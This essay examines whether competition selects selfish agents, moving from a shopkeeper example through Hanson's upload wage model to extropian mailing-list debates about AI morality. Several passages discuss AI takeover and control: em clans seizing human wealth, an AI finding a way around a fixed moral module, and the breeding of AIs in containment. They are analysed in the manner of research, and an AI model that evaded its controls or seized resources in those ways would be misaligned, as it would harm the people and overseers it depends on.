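# Must Rational Agents Be Selfish? Competition, Wages and the Survival of Altruistic Goals

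## The claim that competition makes intelligent agents selfish

Some economists and futurists have argued that intelligent agents, whether people, firms or machines, will in the long run serve only themselves. They reason that an agent that spends money, time or computing power on others has less left to compete with. Rivals who keep everything can cut their prices, buy more equipment or, if they are software, make more copies of themselves. These rivals grow faster, and in time only selfish agents remain. In the 1990s a circle of technology enthusiasts called the extropians applied this reasoning to minds that nobody had built yet. Researchers on AI risk have since applied it to commercial AI systems.

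Suppose two shopkeepers on one street each start with $100,000 of capital and earn 10 percent a year on whatever capital is in the shop. One owner puts all his profit back into the shop. The other gives a fifth of her profit to a hospital and puts back the rest, so her capital grows at 8 percent a year. Her share of their combined capital falls to about 45 percent after ten years, 37 percent after thirty, 14 percent after a century, and 1 percent after roughly 250 years. If the return is r and she gives away a fraction g of her profit, then after t years the ratio of her capital to his is ((1 + (1 − g)r) / (1 + r))^t. That ratio shrinks toward zero for any g above zero, though more slowly when g is smaller.

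She is never poor in this story, and after thirty years her capital has grown tenfold. But her wealth share, the fraction of all wealth that an agent or a type of agent holds, falls. This threatens her shop only if the rival's growth hurts her, for example because he buys in bulk and undercuts her prices. The rival also seems to spend none of his profit on himself. If he spent a fifth of it on sports cars, his capital would grow at 8 percent too, and the two owners' shares would stay equal for ever. So the arithmetic favours the owner who accumulates wealth, who is not quite the person most people picture when they call someone selfish.

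### Three claims under one slogan

People who hold that intelligent agents must be selfish may have any of three claims in mind.

The rationality claim is that rationality requires selfish goals, so anyone who knowingly gives something up for others, with no return, has made a mistake. Philosophers call a close relative of this view rational egoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines it as the view that I ought to do something if and only if, and because, doing it maximises my self-interest. This is a claim about reasons, so if it is true, it applies even to a hermit with no competitors.

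The selection claim is that competition removes agents that are not selfish. It does not imply anything about what anyone ought to do. The generous shopkeeper may reason flawlessly, know exactly what her gifts cost her, and still lose business to her competitors.

The modelling claim is that economists assume selfishness because it is convenient. In *On the Definition of Political Economy*, published in book form in 1844, John Stuart Mill defined political economy as a subject that leaves aside most of human nature and treats people only as beings who want wealth. An economist can use this assumption for a whole career without believing that it describes real people.

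The modelling claim and the selection claim are easily confused, because a convenient assumption starts to look like a finding once a competitive process supports it. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) dropped the textbook assumption that firms maximise profits. He argued that no firm could follow that rule under uncertainty, because each option has a range of possible outcomes and nobody can know in advance which option will pay most. But economists could keep most of their tools, since profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones do not, whatever their owners intended. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read Alchian as licensing economists to model the surviving firms as if they were rational maximisers.

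That defence applies only to firms and their profits, not to the final goals of the people who own them. The owner of a very profitable shop may want every dollar to go to a hospital.

The debate about future minds is mostly about the selection claim. That claim could be true even if rationality permits any goal and the selfish agent in textbooks is only a modeling tool. It is also the only one of the three claims that yields a prediction.

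### Rational, selfish, altruistic

Much of the argument depends on a few words with loose everyday meanings. A rational agent is one whose choices are consistent and serve its goals, whatever those goals are. Rational egoists claim that rationality also requires self-interest, but that claim needs a separate argument. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. An agent is selfish if its final goals concern only its own welfare, survival or wealth. It is altruistic if the welfare of others is among its final goals and it is willing to give up something else it values for their sake. A shopkeeper who sponsors the local football team only because the shirts bring in customers is not altruistic in this sense, even though the team benefits.

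Under these definitions, whether an agent is selfish depends on what it wants, so acting on its own desires is not enough to make it selfish. Someone may object that the generous shopkeeper gives because she wants to, and so is pleasing herself like everybody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example of two soldiers. One throws himself on a grenade to save the others, and another pushes a comrade onto it to save himself. Both do what they most want to do. If that were enough to make an act selfish, the two would be equally selfish, and the word would no longer mark any useful distinction.

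A more serious view, psychological egoism, is that each person has only one ultimate aim, their own welfare. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, gives the case of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. The psychological egoist must say that Pam ultimately wanted some benefit for herself, whether or not she was aware of it. Psychological egoism is a theory about how human beings happen to work. If it were true, there would be no altruistic people for competition to remove, so anyone who makes the selection claim about people assumes that it is false.

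### Choosing selfishness and being selected for it

Selection is a process in which some types of agent grow in number or wealth relative to others, whether or not anyone changes their mind. Alchian illustrated it with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving after a while, although no traveller has learned or decided anything. Moving the gasoline to another road would change the pattern of traffic without any driver changing course. In Alchian's terms, the environment adopts the drivers who keep going, whether or not they have adapted to it, so an observer who saw only those drivers might mistakenly call them foresighted.

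The selection claim works the same way. The mix of goals in the population can shift even if every individual keeps its goals to the end, so the claim does not require the generous shopkeeper to tire of giving or a clever machine to reason its way out of kindness.

This makes the claim harder to dismiss, since pointing to sincere and stubborn altruists does not refute it. But it also weakens the claim, a point defenders sometimes overlook. If survival in the market depends on conduct and not motives, selfish motives give no advantage in themselves. An altruist who postpones her giving and runs her shop exactly as a miser would looks the same as a miser to her customers and her bank. Alchian also set a lower bar for survival than the slogan suggests. A firm needs positive profits, which means being better than its actual competitors, not ideal ones, so a giver may last a long time among wasteful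 rivals.

He also warned against inferring winners' character from the fact that they won. If two million Parisians paired off and each pair tossed a coin once a second, eight hours a day, until the winner of the first toss lost the lead, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If they left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years, by luck alone. A family firm that has flourished for a century under hard-hearted owners is therefore weak evidence that hard-heartedness is profitable, unless one knows how many such firms started out and what became of them.

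### Oneself, one's lineage, one's owner

The word "selfish" is also ambiguous about who benefits. Selection favours whatever makes a type of agent more common, which may not be what is best for an individual agent of that type.

A mother who goes hungry so that her children can eat serves her lineage, meaning an agent together with its copies and descendants, and natural selection may well favour her. But if she wants the children to do well for their own sake, she is an altruist by the definition above, and the evolutionary history of that desire does not make it a desire for her own welfare. Software would widen the gap between an agent's own welfare and its lineage's success. An upload is a working computer model of a particular human brain, and a computer can copy it like any other file. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) expected selection among uploads to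 favour values that bring the whole line of copies the highest long-term return and to eliminate spending on "frills", which could easily include one copy's comfort. An agent with such values might accept drudgery, or its own deletion, if that left the line richer.

An agent may also multiply because it serves its owner. Sheepdogs are common because shepherds breed the dogs that herd well, and a dog that looked after its own interests at the expense of the flock would leave few pups. Similarly, a company may run a million copies of a program because it makes money for the company, even if the program has no interest in its own survival or wealth. If the owners are selfish, competition has produced selfish owners and obedient machines, which may be better or worse than selfish machines, depending on the owners.

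### The extropians

The extropians, a technology-minded and largely libertarian movement of the late 1980s and 1990s centred in California, argued about this most persistently. Max More, a philosopher from Bristol, and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, with a first printing of 50 copies according to Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*. The title was coined to mean the opposite of entropy. They founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, but Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, judged that the movement's email list mattered more than its conferences. The list began in 1991, according to More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, written for prospective members. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a magazine portrait for the British *Observer*, reported about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on the list. McClellan also named Ayn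 Rand and Friedrich Hayek among the movement's influences and called Hanson chief among its thinkers.

Accounts differ on how libertarian the extropians were. Goertzel, an AI researcher who liked many of them but disliked their politics, thought the vast majority wanted to abolish government or nearly so. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, More (1997) granted that most members might call themselves libertarian but insisted that the movement's principles did not require it, and he described an imaginary extropian who favoured taxes for school vouchers. The principles did include "spontaneous order", Hayek's idea that order can arise from many separate choices without a planner. People who already thought about markets this way were quick to think about the evolution of minds in the same way, and probably quicker than most to expect selfish minds to do well. When Goertzel suggested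 on the list that compassion might be an ethical universal, he got some abuse and what he called "Ayn Rand-ish refutations".

Their interest in the motives of future minds was practical. Many of them expected uploads and superhuman AI and hoped to live to see both, and some had arranged to have their bodies frozen in case they died first. In 1996, More worried that superintelligent programs with no regard for human interests could use the computer networks for extortion, and he wanted their builders to pay attention to the values they put in. Hanson (1996), in *Re: Thinking about the future*, replied that More overestimated the importance of values and underestimated that of institutions. He wrote that affection has little to do with why tall people have not slaughtered short people, and that the AI to fear was one that did your job better and for less. Two years later, the philosopher Nick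 Bostrom had an exchange with Yudkowsky (1998), who expected any real moral truth to bind superintelligent minds too. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and in the same month he warned against letting "a selfish superintelligence" destroy humanity. Members also argued at length over whether an AI would work for free.

Selection theory also appealed to them as a way to guess what future minds will want, which seems hopeless if those minds will be as far above humans as humans are above insects. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed this problem on the list, and Hal Finney answered that insects do predict humans a little. A butterfly that flees from large animals is roughly right about the part of human behaviour that affects it. Finney thought Hanson's reasoning from selection might give people a similarly crude but useful way to predict minds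 they could not otherwise understand.

### Where the sides part

Giving may slow an altruist's growth less than the shopkeeper example suggests. The example assumes that she would otherwise have invested every dollar she gave, and that her selfish rival put every dollar back into his business. Real selfish agents also spend money on themselves. If an altruist pays for her gifts by living more plainly than her rivals, or invests now and gives later, her growth need not suffer, and the first step of the selection claim fails.

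A second disagreement is over what selection rewards. *The Selfish Machine* describes natural selection as ruthlessly competitive, with altruism evolving only under specific conditions. Most people on both sides would accept that such conditions exist, but they disagree about how common they will be among agents that trade repeatedly, know each other's records, or are copies of one another.

Customers, lenders, employers and owners also decide which agents get resources, and they may prefer an honest or devoted agent to a grasping one. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* contrasts human beings, who are stuck with the competitive motives they evolved, with machines, whose motives people can design. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Singularity: AI Morality*, allowed that people might at first try to make weak AIs moral, in the hope that more powerful descendants would inherit some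 of that morality. It is unclear whether the inherited morality would survive competition among the descendants or among the designers.

The last question is whether anyone can restrain the competition. One list member proposed that an intelligent species could take charge of its own evolution. Hanson (2003) replied that this is impossible in the long run without unified control over the universe, because the preferences that last are the ones that leave the most progeny. Weisgerber (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, had argued that evolution follows mathematically from replicating agents, mutation and limited resources, however intelligent the agents are. Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, took the danger just as seriously and argued that avoiding the worst outcomes would require what he called a singleton, a world order with a single independent decision-making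 power at the top level, which might or might not be a world government. Hanson conceded that a power controlling all life on Earth could steer selection toward its own ends, but it might eventually meet rivals from elsewhere that had not held themselves back.

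## How cheap copying drives down wages and selects values

The shopkeeper who gives to a hospital falls behind competitors over decades. Hanson's essay on uploads describes a labour market in which the same thing could happen almost at once. In his scenario, uploads arrive before anyone knows how to write human-level AI, so human skills stay in demand, and a factory can now supply them. A child takes two decades to raise and train, but a copy of a working lawyer can start as soon as someone builds a computer to run it.

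### Copies on credit

Hanson's example is an upload who practises contract law. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with nothing. Hanson thought she might well agree if the copy would find its life worth living. He supposed it would if its wages, plus interest on any money it received at the start, covered some minimum standard of living.

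If wages are well above that minimum, an upload can multiply without savings. A lender who expects to be repaid buys the computer, and the copy repays the loan from its earnings and still has enough left for a life it is glad to have. Hanson allowed that the upload might also like the company of her copies, or dislike the competition. Together, these considerations determine the lowest income at which she will agree to another copy. This can also be called her reservation wage, the term economists use for the lowest pay a person will accept for a job.

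She will keep agreeing until pay falls to that number. Most uploads may refuse to think this way, but Hanson argued that even a few willing ones would lower pay for the whole profession, since each could supply as many workers as the market would take. Many of the earlier lawyers would lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rose, and a large fraction of the new ones would be copies of one person.

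### Following the wage down

Suppose a computer that can run an upload costs 20 a year, including power and loan repayments. Clients spend a total of 100,000 a year on contract lawyers whatever the price, so 1,000 lawyers would earn 100 each and 2,000 would earn 50 each. Three uploads, Ana, Ben and Carla, are equally good at the work. Ana will work for at least 80 a year, Ben for at least 50 and Carla for at least 25. After paying for the computer, that would leave Ana with 60, Ben with 30 and Carla with 5.

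At a wage of 100, all three make copies of themselves. When there are 1,250 lawyers, pay has dropped to 80 and Ana stops making copies. As pay falls below 80, her existing copies leave the profession. Ben stops at 50, when there is work for 2,000 lawyers. Pay reaches 25 when there are 4,000 lawyers, all of them copies of Carla. Ana and Ben still won't work for less than 80 and 50 respectively, so nobody hires them.

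The fall in pay from 50 to 25 needs an extra assumption, because once Ben has gone, Carla's copies have no competitors. If they acted together, they could stop copying at a little over 2,000 and keep pay just below 50. Hanson suggested that some families of copies might centralise the decision about how many to make in order to control prices. His forecast that pay falls to the lowest acceptable wage assumes that there are too many willing uploads for them to conspire. One rival with a reservation wage close to Carla's might be enough to bring pay down close to 25.

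Carla's 25 is still 5 more than her computer costs. Hanson thought wages could stop falling in either of two ways. They might reach a values limit, where no capable upload would make copies for less, or a subsistence limit, where a worker on any lower income would work so much worse that she could not earn even that. Given people's current values, he expected wages to reach the values limit first, because few people who would be productive as uploads would work for bare subsistence.

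But Hanson expected values to change. Someone who would do Carla's work for 22 is a safer borrower than Carla, because that person's pay could fall further before they gave up. Lenders would therefore look for the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", and their search would change the population faster than blind evolution could. Hanson mentioned that someone might also try to reshape an upload's values with drugs or torture, restarting from the same saved copy after each failure. He did not recommend this and suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

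### A gift of 3 a year

Dora has the same skill as Carla and needs the same 5 a year for herself, but she also insists on giving 3 a year to a hospital, so her reservation wage is 28. While lawyers earn more than that, lenders will finance copies of both women. At 27, a copy of Dora could pay for its computer and its own needs but not for the whole gift, so Dora makes no more copies. Carla keeps making copies until the wage falls to 25. The profession ends up with 4,000 Carlas and no Doras, and none of these lawyers gives to the hospital.

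The disappearance of altruists is an inference from Hanson's prediction that uploads would give up "frills". Hanson never uses the word "selfish" or discusses charity in his essay. The inference is a small one, since a gift to a hospital does look like a frill that adds too little to long-term productivity to cover its cost. But it also relies on several details of Dora's case.

She treats the gift as a condition of working. If she gave only when she could afford to, her reservation wage would be 25 and she would survive alongside Carla. She could also keep up the full gift by learning to live on 2 a year instead of 5. Her demand for extra money drives her out, whatever she wants the money for. An upload who insisted on 3 a year for virtual skiing would drop out at the same wage.

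Dora's work is also no better than Carla's. Hanson specified in a footnote that the wages in his argument are per unit of product, not per hour. If Dora got 12 percent more done in a year, she could charge 28 and cost her clients no more than Carla does. Devotion could plausibly lead Dora to work that much harder, but Carla could just as plausibly do so to pay off her loan.

Dora's altruism can only raise the wage she asks for, but an upload who cared about the clients themselves might ask for less than Carla, and a worker who wanted no pay would underbid everyone. In a 2016 Econlib critique of Hanson's later work, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why the most copied people would not be humble workaholics with little personal life, content to serve their employers selflessly. Caplan accepted that selection would be severe and concluded that it would produce docility. A docile worker need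 not be altruistic, since she may have few wants of any kind. But she is even further from the grasping survivor people usually imagine when they hear that competition makes agents selfish.

### What the winners want

Hanson expected the values that earn a lineage the most in the long run to win, and those values do not always call for the lowest possible wage. Uploads who copied themselves wildly just because they liked the idea of having many copies would be numerous for a while, then fall behind in both wealth and population. Uploads too shy to copy themselves would also fall behind. Leisure could survive as an investment if rested workers earned more. Hanson expressly did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible.

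Selection would also favour uploads who do not cling to life. Suppose that a new copy costs 20 and has one chance in ten of winning a contract worth 500. If it fails, it runs out of money and the owner of the computer switches it off. The average return is 50 on a cost of 20, so a lineage that takes many such chances will grow. An upload who regards being switched off as death will refuse. Another may see it as Hanson suggested, as losing only the experiences since the last copying, much like forgetting a party because one was too drunk. He expected evolution to favour this more relaxed attitude.

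*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a world in which most ems, short for brain emulations, are temporary copies that split off to do a task and then end or retire. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson explained that an em that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs a computer all day, while a copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs it for a third of the time. An individual whose strongest final goal was its own survival would be badly suited to that job.

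Hanson thinks the hardest values to change would be those for having children. A new child might bring fresh perspectives, but adult copies could also bring them, and cheaply, so raising a child would rarely be a good investment. Here the essay comes closest to predicting the loss of a common form of altruism. Parents who insisted on supporting a child out of their wages would be in Dora's position, but with higher expenses.

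### Malthusian selection of preferences

Hanson cited the economists Hansson and Stuart (1990) for the idea that selection shapes what people want. Their paper, *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, models a population that grows until its resources can support no more people, as Thomas Malthus described in 1798. In equilibrium, all agents have the preferences that maximize their biological fitness given their resources, and the population is the largest that the environment can sustain.

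The people this process selects make sacrifices for their descendants. They follow what growth theorists call the golden rule, the rate of saving that gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations. Saving less would leave later generations poorer, while saving more would require each generation to give up consumption to maintain capital that adds too little to justify this. An impatient parent might give her children's welfare a weight δ and her grandchildren's a weight δ², with δ less than one. Hansson and Stuart's agents act as if δ equals one, giving every later generation at least as much weight as their own. They therefore show a great deal of concern for others, but the model gives no reason to extend it beyond the family.

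People today do not seem to live this way. Collins (2013) points out in *Natural selection and saving* that savings rates in rich Western countries are well below the golden-rule level. Human preferences may lag behind a changing environment, or the model may leave out something important, such as risks that affect everyone at once.

Sexual reproduction also makes a difference. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, allowed for it and found that selection should leave people impatient, with a long-term interest rate of ln 2, or about 0.69, per generation, which is around 2 percent a year. Roughly speaking, a child carries half of a parent's genes, so a benefit to the child has to be twice as large before it repays the parent's sacrifice in evolutionary terms. A copy carries everything. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, a message to the extropians' list,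 argued that the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction should therefore win out, and predicted a future of very patient, risk-averse agents. (He credited the factor of two per generation to Hansson and Stuart, but it matches Rogers's result.)

All this is slow among ordinary humans. Hanson's 1994 essay mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who had averaged nine children per family for a century, but Hanson expected economies to soon grow faster than people could have babies. The upload population could grow as fast as factories made computers.

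### Would wages really fall?

Selection of this kind is severe only if pay gets close to the lowest wage that any capable worker will accept. A few years after the essay, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the wage forecast into a formal model. In its simplest version the output of the economy is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour is the sum of human workers, H, and machines intelligent enough to replace them, U. While such machines cost too much to build, U is zero and the human wage is αY/H, so pay rises with output per person. Once the machines are worth building, investors buy them until an extra one earns no more than an extra ordinary computer. From then on, pay follows the price of computers. Hanson assumed that this price halves every two years, so a wage of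 80 would fall to 40 in two years and to 2.50 in ten. Better technology elsewhere in the economy would not save it, because investors would respond by building more machines. Meanwhile the economy's growth rate would rise from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent.

A more detailed version has many kinds of job, which machines take over one by one. A machine that does one job well makes the remaining jobs more valuable, so human wages can rise for a long time before they collapse. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations where tasks complement each other. More productive capital first raises wages, then cancels that gain by confining workers to a shrinking set of tasks. If that is right, rising wages early in automation are poor evidence of what wages will do later.

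Hanson also described two ways wages could keep rising. People might go on paying for services that only a human can provide, for example because being served by a real person carries status. Or the human advantage in the last few jobs might have no upper limit.

*The Age of Em* makes a less extreme forecast than the formula. Hanson expects that by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs, and found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Carla's computer costs 20, so her wage could be anything up to 80. In a passage that Caplan quoted in another Econlib post, Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organised to avoid competing. In the formula he gave io9, an em's wage equals the cost of the computer, plus the cost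 of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus a term for this willingness, which is whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

How far wages rise above subsistence matters a good deal to Dora. Bayesian Investor, reviewing *The Age of Em* (2016), asked whether wages would be 1 percent or 50 percent above subsistence, and took Hanson to be hinting at 50. If subsistence is 20, a wage 50 percent above it is 30, and Dora can work, give her 3 and have a little left over. At 1 percent above, she earns 20.20 and cannot even support herself. But a wage of 30 lasts only while the market has no Carla, or not enough copies of her. The number of Carlas among the candidates is an empirical question about human beings, and Hanson's essay offers no data on it.

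In the book, most wages go to about 1,000 clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. The clans would presumably differ in skill, temperament and experience, and a gift of 3 might be a small handicap compared with those differences. In the first chapter after the *Introduction*, Hanson expects ems to be, among other things, more agreeable, honest, cooperative and trusted than people today. He also expects clans to help their members. So in his own forecast, strong competition for jobs is compatible with a population that sounds pleasant to work with.

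Economists now ask the same wage question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in every kind of work. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* starts from a production function with only labour and ordinary capital. If AGI adds workers much faster than anyone can build factories and railways, each worker has less to work with, and wages fall. If everything grows in proportion, wages stay the same, as they would if someone duplicated the Earth with its workers, tools and land.

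Nobody can duplicate land, though, which is why Epoch AI is pessimistic about wages in the long run. The pressure may build slowly. Suppose land accounts for a tenth of production, so the exponents on labour and capital add up to 0.9. If labour and capital both grow by a factor c, wages change by a factor of c^(−0.1). A thousandfold expansion then halves wages, and technology that doubled productivity over the same period would offset this. Epoch AI expects innovation to do so for a while, then run into physical limits. Its author guessed at a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below human subsistence by 2045, and 2 in 3 by 2125.

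Comparative advantage implies that people and machines can both gain by specialising and trading, even if the machines are better at everything, but it does not guarantee that a person's share of the gain will buy enough food. In an economy of human workers, starvation would eventually shrink the workforce and push pay back up to subsistence. With AGI in the market, the floor on wages is the cost of running a machine, which could be far below subsistence.

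Machine owners would also earn less on each machine. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI capital is a perfect substitute for labour, so adding more of it lowers both the wage and the rent that AI capital earns. Investors presumably stop building when the rent no longer covers their costs, so wages can fall only about as far as the cost of machines does.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) concludes that in an economy with AGI, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed to reproduce a person's work, meaning the value of those resources in their next best use, and labour's share of total income goes to zero. Fortune (2026) described this ceiling on pay as low in the long run, but it may be low only relative to the size of the economy. IP Carrier (2025) quotes Restrepo as saying that average wages would be higher than before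 AGI.

### If wages stay high, or capital earns most of the income

An upload can give away only what is left of its pay after running costs, so a high wage does not necessarily leave it anything to give. Suppose computing power becomes so valuable that Carla's computer rents for 200 a year instead of 20. A human lawyer of equal skill can now earn about 200 and keep all of it, since she has no computer to rent. Carla now needs 205 and Dora needs 208, so Dora still drops out first. Restrepo's result, if it holds, therefore helps human altruists who work for a living but makes little difference to altruistic software.

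Governments might instead keep wages up by limiting the number of uploads. In 2006 Hanson debated his forecast with the bioethicist James Hughes, who had called it a "dismal, elitist utopia" (Hanson and Hughes 2007, *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*). Hanson replied that he was forecasting, not recommending. He argued that the only way to keep upload wages far above the cost of making uploads was to prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing, and that even this would not stop selection unless the number of copies of each individual was also strictly limited.

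The lawyer example shows why both limits are necessary. Suppose a government allows only 1,250 upload lawyers, which holds pay at 80, and auctions the permits. Carla can bid up to 55 a year for each permit and still keep her 25. Dora can bid only 52, Ben 30 and Ana nothing, so Carla's copies get all 1,250 permits. If the law also limits each person to 400 copies, Carla, Dora and Ben can have 400 each, which leaves 50 for Ana. The government would have to enforce such a law against hidden copies, and every clan would have a reason to cheat.

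The argument from wages applies less to agents who live on capital. When Carla's 4,000 copies earn 100,000 between them, they spend 80,000 on computers, power and loans and keep 20,000. The people who own the hardware or made the loans therefore hold most of the money that anyone could give away. An owner who wants to support a hospital can do it from her returns, without asking an employer for a higher wage. Dora could also use capital to fund her giving. If she gave each copy an endowment of 60, invested at 5 percent, the interest would cover the gift of 3 and the copy could work for 25, the same as Carla. That money would then not be available to finance more copies, so her lineage might still grow more slowly, but because of saving and wealth shares rather than wages.

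Hanson expected or hoped that most biological people would be owners. In the 1994 essay, people who hold a broad mix of assets can stop working and still get richer, because they gain more on their investments than they lose in wages. In Econlib (2011), Caplan reported a conversation with Hanson and summed up their shared view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon thought that growing populations make people richer. In Caplan and Hanson's view, wages would fall to machine subsistence for people and machines alike, but people would live well on land, capital and the robots they owned. People who owned nothing would be in trouble, and Hanson told io9 that they might or might not receive charity.

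That comfort also depends on the machines respecting property. In his 2016 critique, Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance would be around 40 percent per human year, because ems would live through millennia in that time. He thought selection for docility would remove the danger. Hanson relied more on shared institutions. He compared humans in the em era to today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob or kill, partly because doing so would threaten a legal and financial system that workers also need.

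## The mailing-list dispute over whether an AI would work for free

Carla and Dora want more than the price of their computers because they began as human beings and kept their human wants. A program written from scratch might not have those wants. It would then have no reservation wage above its running costs, and the argument from wages would have to be redone for such programs. The extropians argued about such minds on their email list in the late 1990s, and Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were still arguing about them in 2008.

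### Burch's objection

In December 1999 Greg Burch praised another list member's article about the coming century but rejected its prediction that people would no longer have to work. He wrote that an AI that could truly replace a human would effectively be human and "won't work for free".

Yudkowsky called this "a tad anthropomorphic". He argued that people demand pay because of how they evolved. Those who let others exploit them left fewer children, so people today have both selfishness and social instincts against exploitation. Evolution still allowed some generosity, such as giving to charity or, for a few rich people, full-time altruism, because neither stops people from having descendants. An AI has no such ancestry. It might develop its own ethical code and ask for something in return, but Yudkowsky saw no particular reason for it to insist on a fair trade.

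The AI might ask for raw material to build processors, or for human help in creating a superintelligence. But it would need no rest and could work 24,000 subjective hours a day, so it could easily trade a million hours of its time for one hour of a human's. A million hours is 500 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year, and the AI would finish it in six weeks. If the human hour is worth $50, the AI is charging a two-hundredth of a cent per hour, which isn't free but would be negligible to most employers.

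Burch was right about AIs that are uploads of people like him. An upload of Burch would presumably want what he wants, and would resent working for nothing. For a mind built in some other way, he needed a reason to think that the ability to do a job brings a desire for pay with it. Even negotiation doesn't supply that reason, because a good negotiator has to care about getting a good deal for her client, as many lawyers do, rather than for herself.

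Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, illustrated the idea with an AI that controls a city's traffic. It needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to model the traffic well, so it has a reason to object if someone removes a gigabyte. It objects for the sake of the traffic, and values its memory as a person values a useful computer. Yudkowsky argues that human goals revolve around the word "I" because natural selection worked mainly on individuals. An AI would have self-centred goals only if something put them there, so an unselfish AI would not be a brainwashed selfish one.

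This applies to AIs whose goals come from a designer. An AI produced by a breeding programme has ancestors too, and Hanson had proposed such a programme a year before Burch's message.

### How to make an AI moral

The discussion of December 1998, partly under the heading "Singularity: AI Morality", was about how to get a superintelligence to treat people well. It started when Bostrom disputed Yudkowsky's premise that nobody yet knows what the objective morality is. Bostrom (1998) wanted people to define a moral system that places great value on human survival, and to give the superintelligence "a strong desire to live by this moral system". He trusted the machine to work out how the system applied to particular cases. But it had to be given the desire separately, because a mind can recognise what is good without caring about it.

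Yudkowsky (1998) asked what would happen if the builders got the values wrong. He warned that an AI with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive in misery for billions of years and forbid them to change. Bostrom admitted that a mistake could be disastrous, but he thought safeguards would make one less likely. One such safeguard was a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. He also thought there were enough resources in the universe to be generous to a few inefficient humans who refused to upload.

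Yudkowsky preferred to program the AI to look for correct answers and let it work out for itself what was moral. He argued that as an AI improved itself, any error in its first instructions would either cancel out or grow. He had some hope that errors would cancel out in an AI designed to seek the truth, but none if it was designed to defend a list of values. He even said that making sure superintelligences would be kind to humans was as immoral as torturing children to death.

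Billy Brown, arguing as a programmer, doubted that anyone could build morality into an AI at all. He argued that a fixed moral module would break sooner or later, or the AI would find a way around it, and that a flexible one would mutate. Hanson (1998) answered that people could create many different AIs, watch how they treated one another in contained environments, keep selecting the ones that behaved morally, and release them once the behaviour seemed stable. But he expected evolutionary pressure to resume in the wider world. He thought people could be confident only if moral behaviour benefited an AI in a world where most other creatures also behaved morally.

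Suppose the breeders release a population in which 99 of every 100 AIs share what they have, and sharing leaves an AI with 1 percent fewer copies per generation than a non-sharer. After 100 generations, sharers still make up 97 percent of the population. After 500 they are down to 39 percent, and after 1,000 to less than half of 1 percent. If other AIs prefer to deal with sharers, and a sharer therefore makes 1 percent more copies, the few non-sharers dwindle instead. The breeders choose the starting mix, but over enough generations it matters less than whether sharers or non-sharers make more copies. A long run of good behaviour would also be poor evidence that sharing will last, because the proportion of sharers barely falls in the first hundred generations even when they are dying out.

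Yudkowsky objected that any AI people could safely contain was not the kind they needed to worry about. He would rather have "three million lines of Asimov Laws written in COBOL" (Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots, in an old business programming language) than run evolutionary simulations. His later theory of selfishness suggests a good reason for that preference, since a long process of selection made people selfish. Hanson replied that written laws have the same weakness as breeding, because people can impose them only on weak AIs and must then hope that those AIs won't want to remove the laws once they become powerful.

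### Yudkowsky changes his mind

In the same month Yudkowsky wrote that he had once predicted the Powers, the list's name for superintelligences, would be ethical, and had been happy until he admitted he had no idea what "ethical" meant. By March 1999 he was calling the Powers' treatment of humanity a coin flip, and he still thought it pointless to second-guess them. That August he said he served an unspecified "that-which-is-right" and would oppose anyone who tried to program either human extinction or Asimov's laws into the first AIs.

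About a decade later, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky criticized his 1997 reasoning. He had argued that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility doesn't affect any decision and one can act as if life does have a meaning. Since people had failed to discover that meaning, he concluded, they should build a superintelligence that could. He later found many flaws in this argument, including an unstated assumption that any logic able to compel an arbitrary mind to act must be what human beings mean by "right".

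Yudkowsky dated the break to some time after 2002, when he began to think of intelligence as a process that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Such a process would steer toward whatever its goals specified, good or bad. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he concluded that his old design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. In a message of December 2004, he blamed the mistake partly on the relatives and others who kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought they were wrong about humans, and that arguing with them had made him more likely to misjudge machines.

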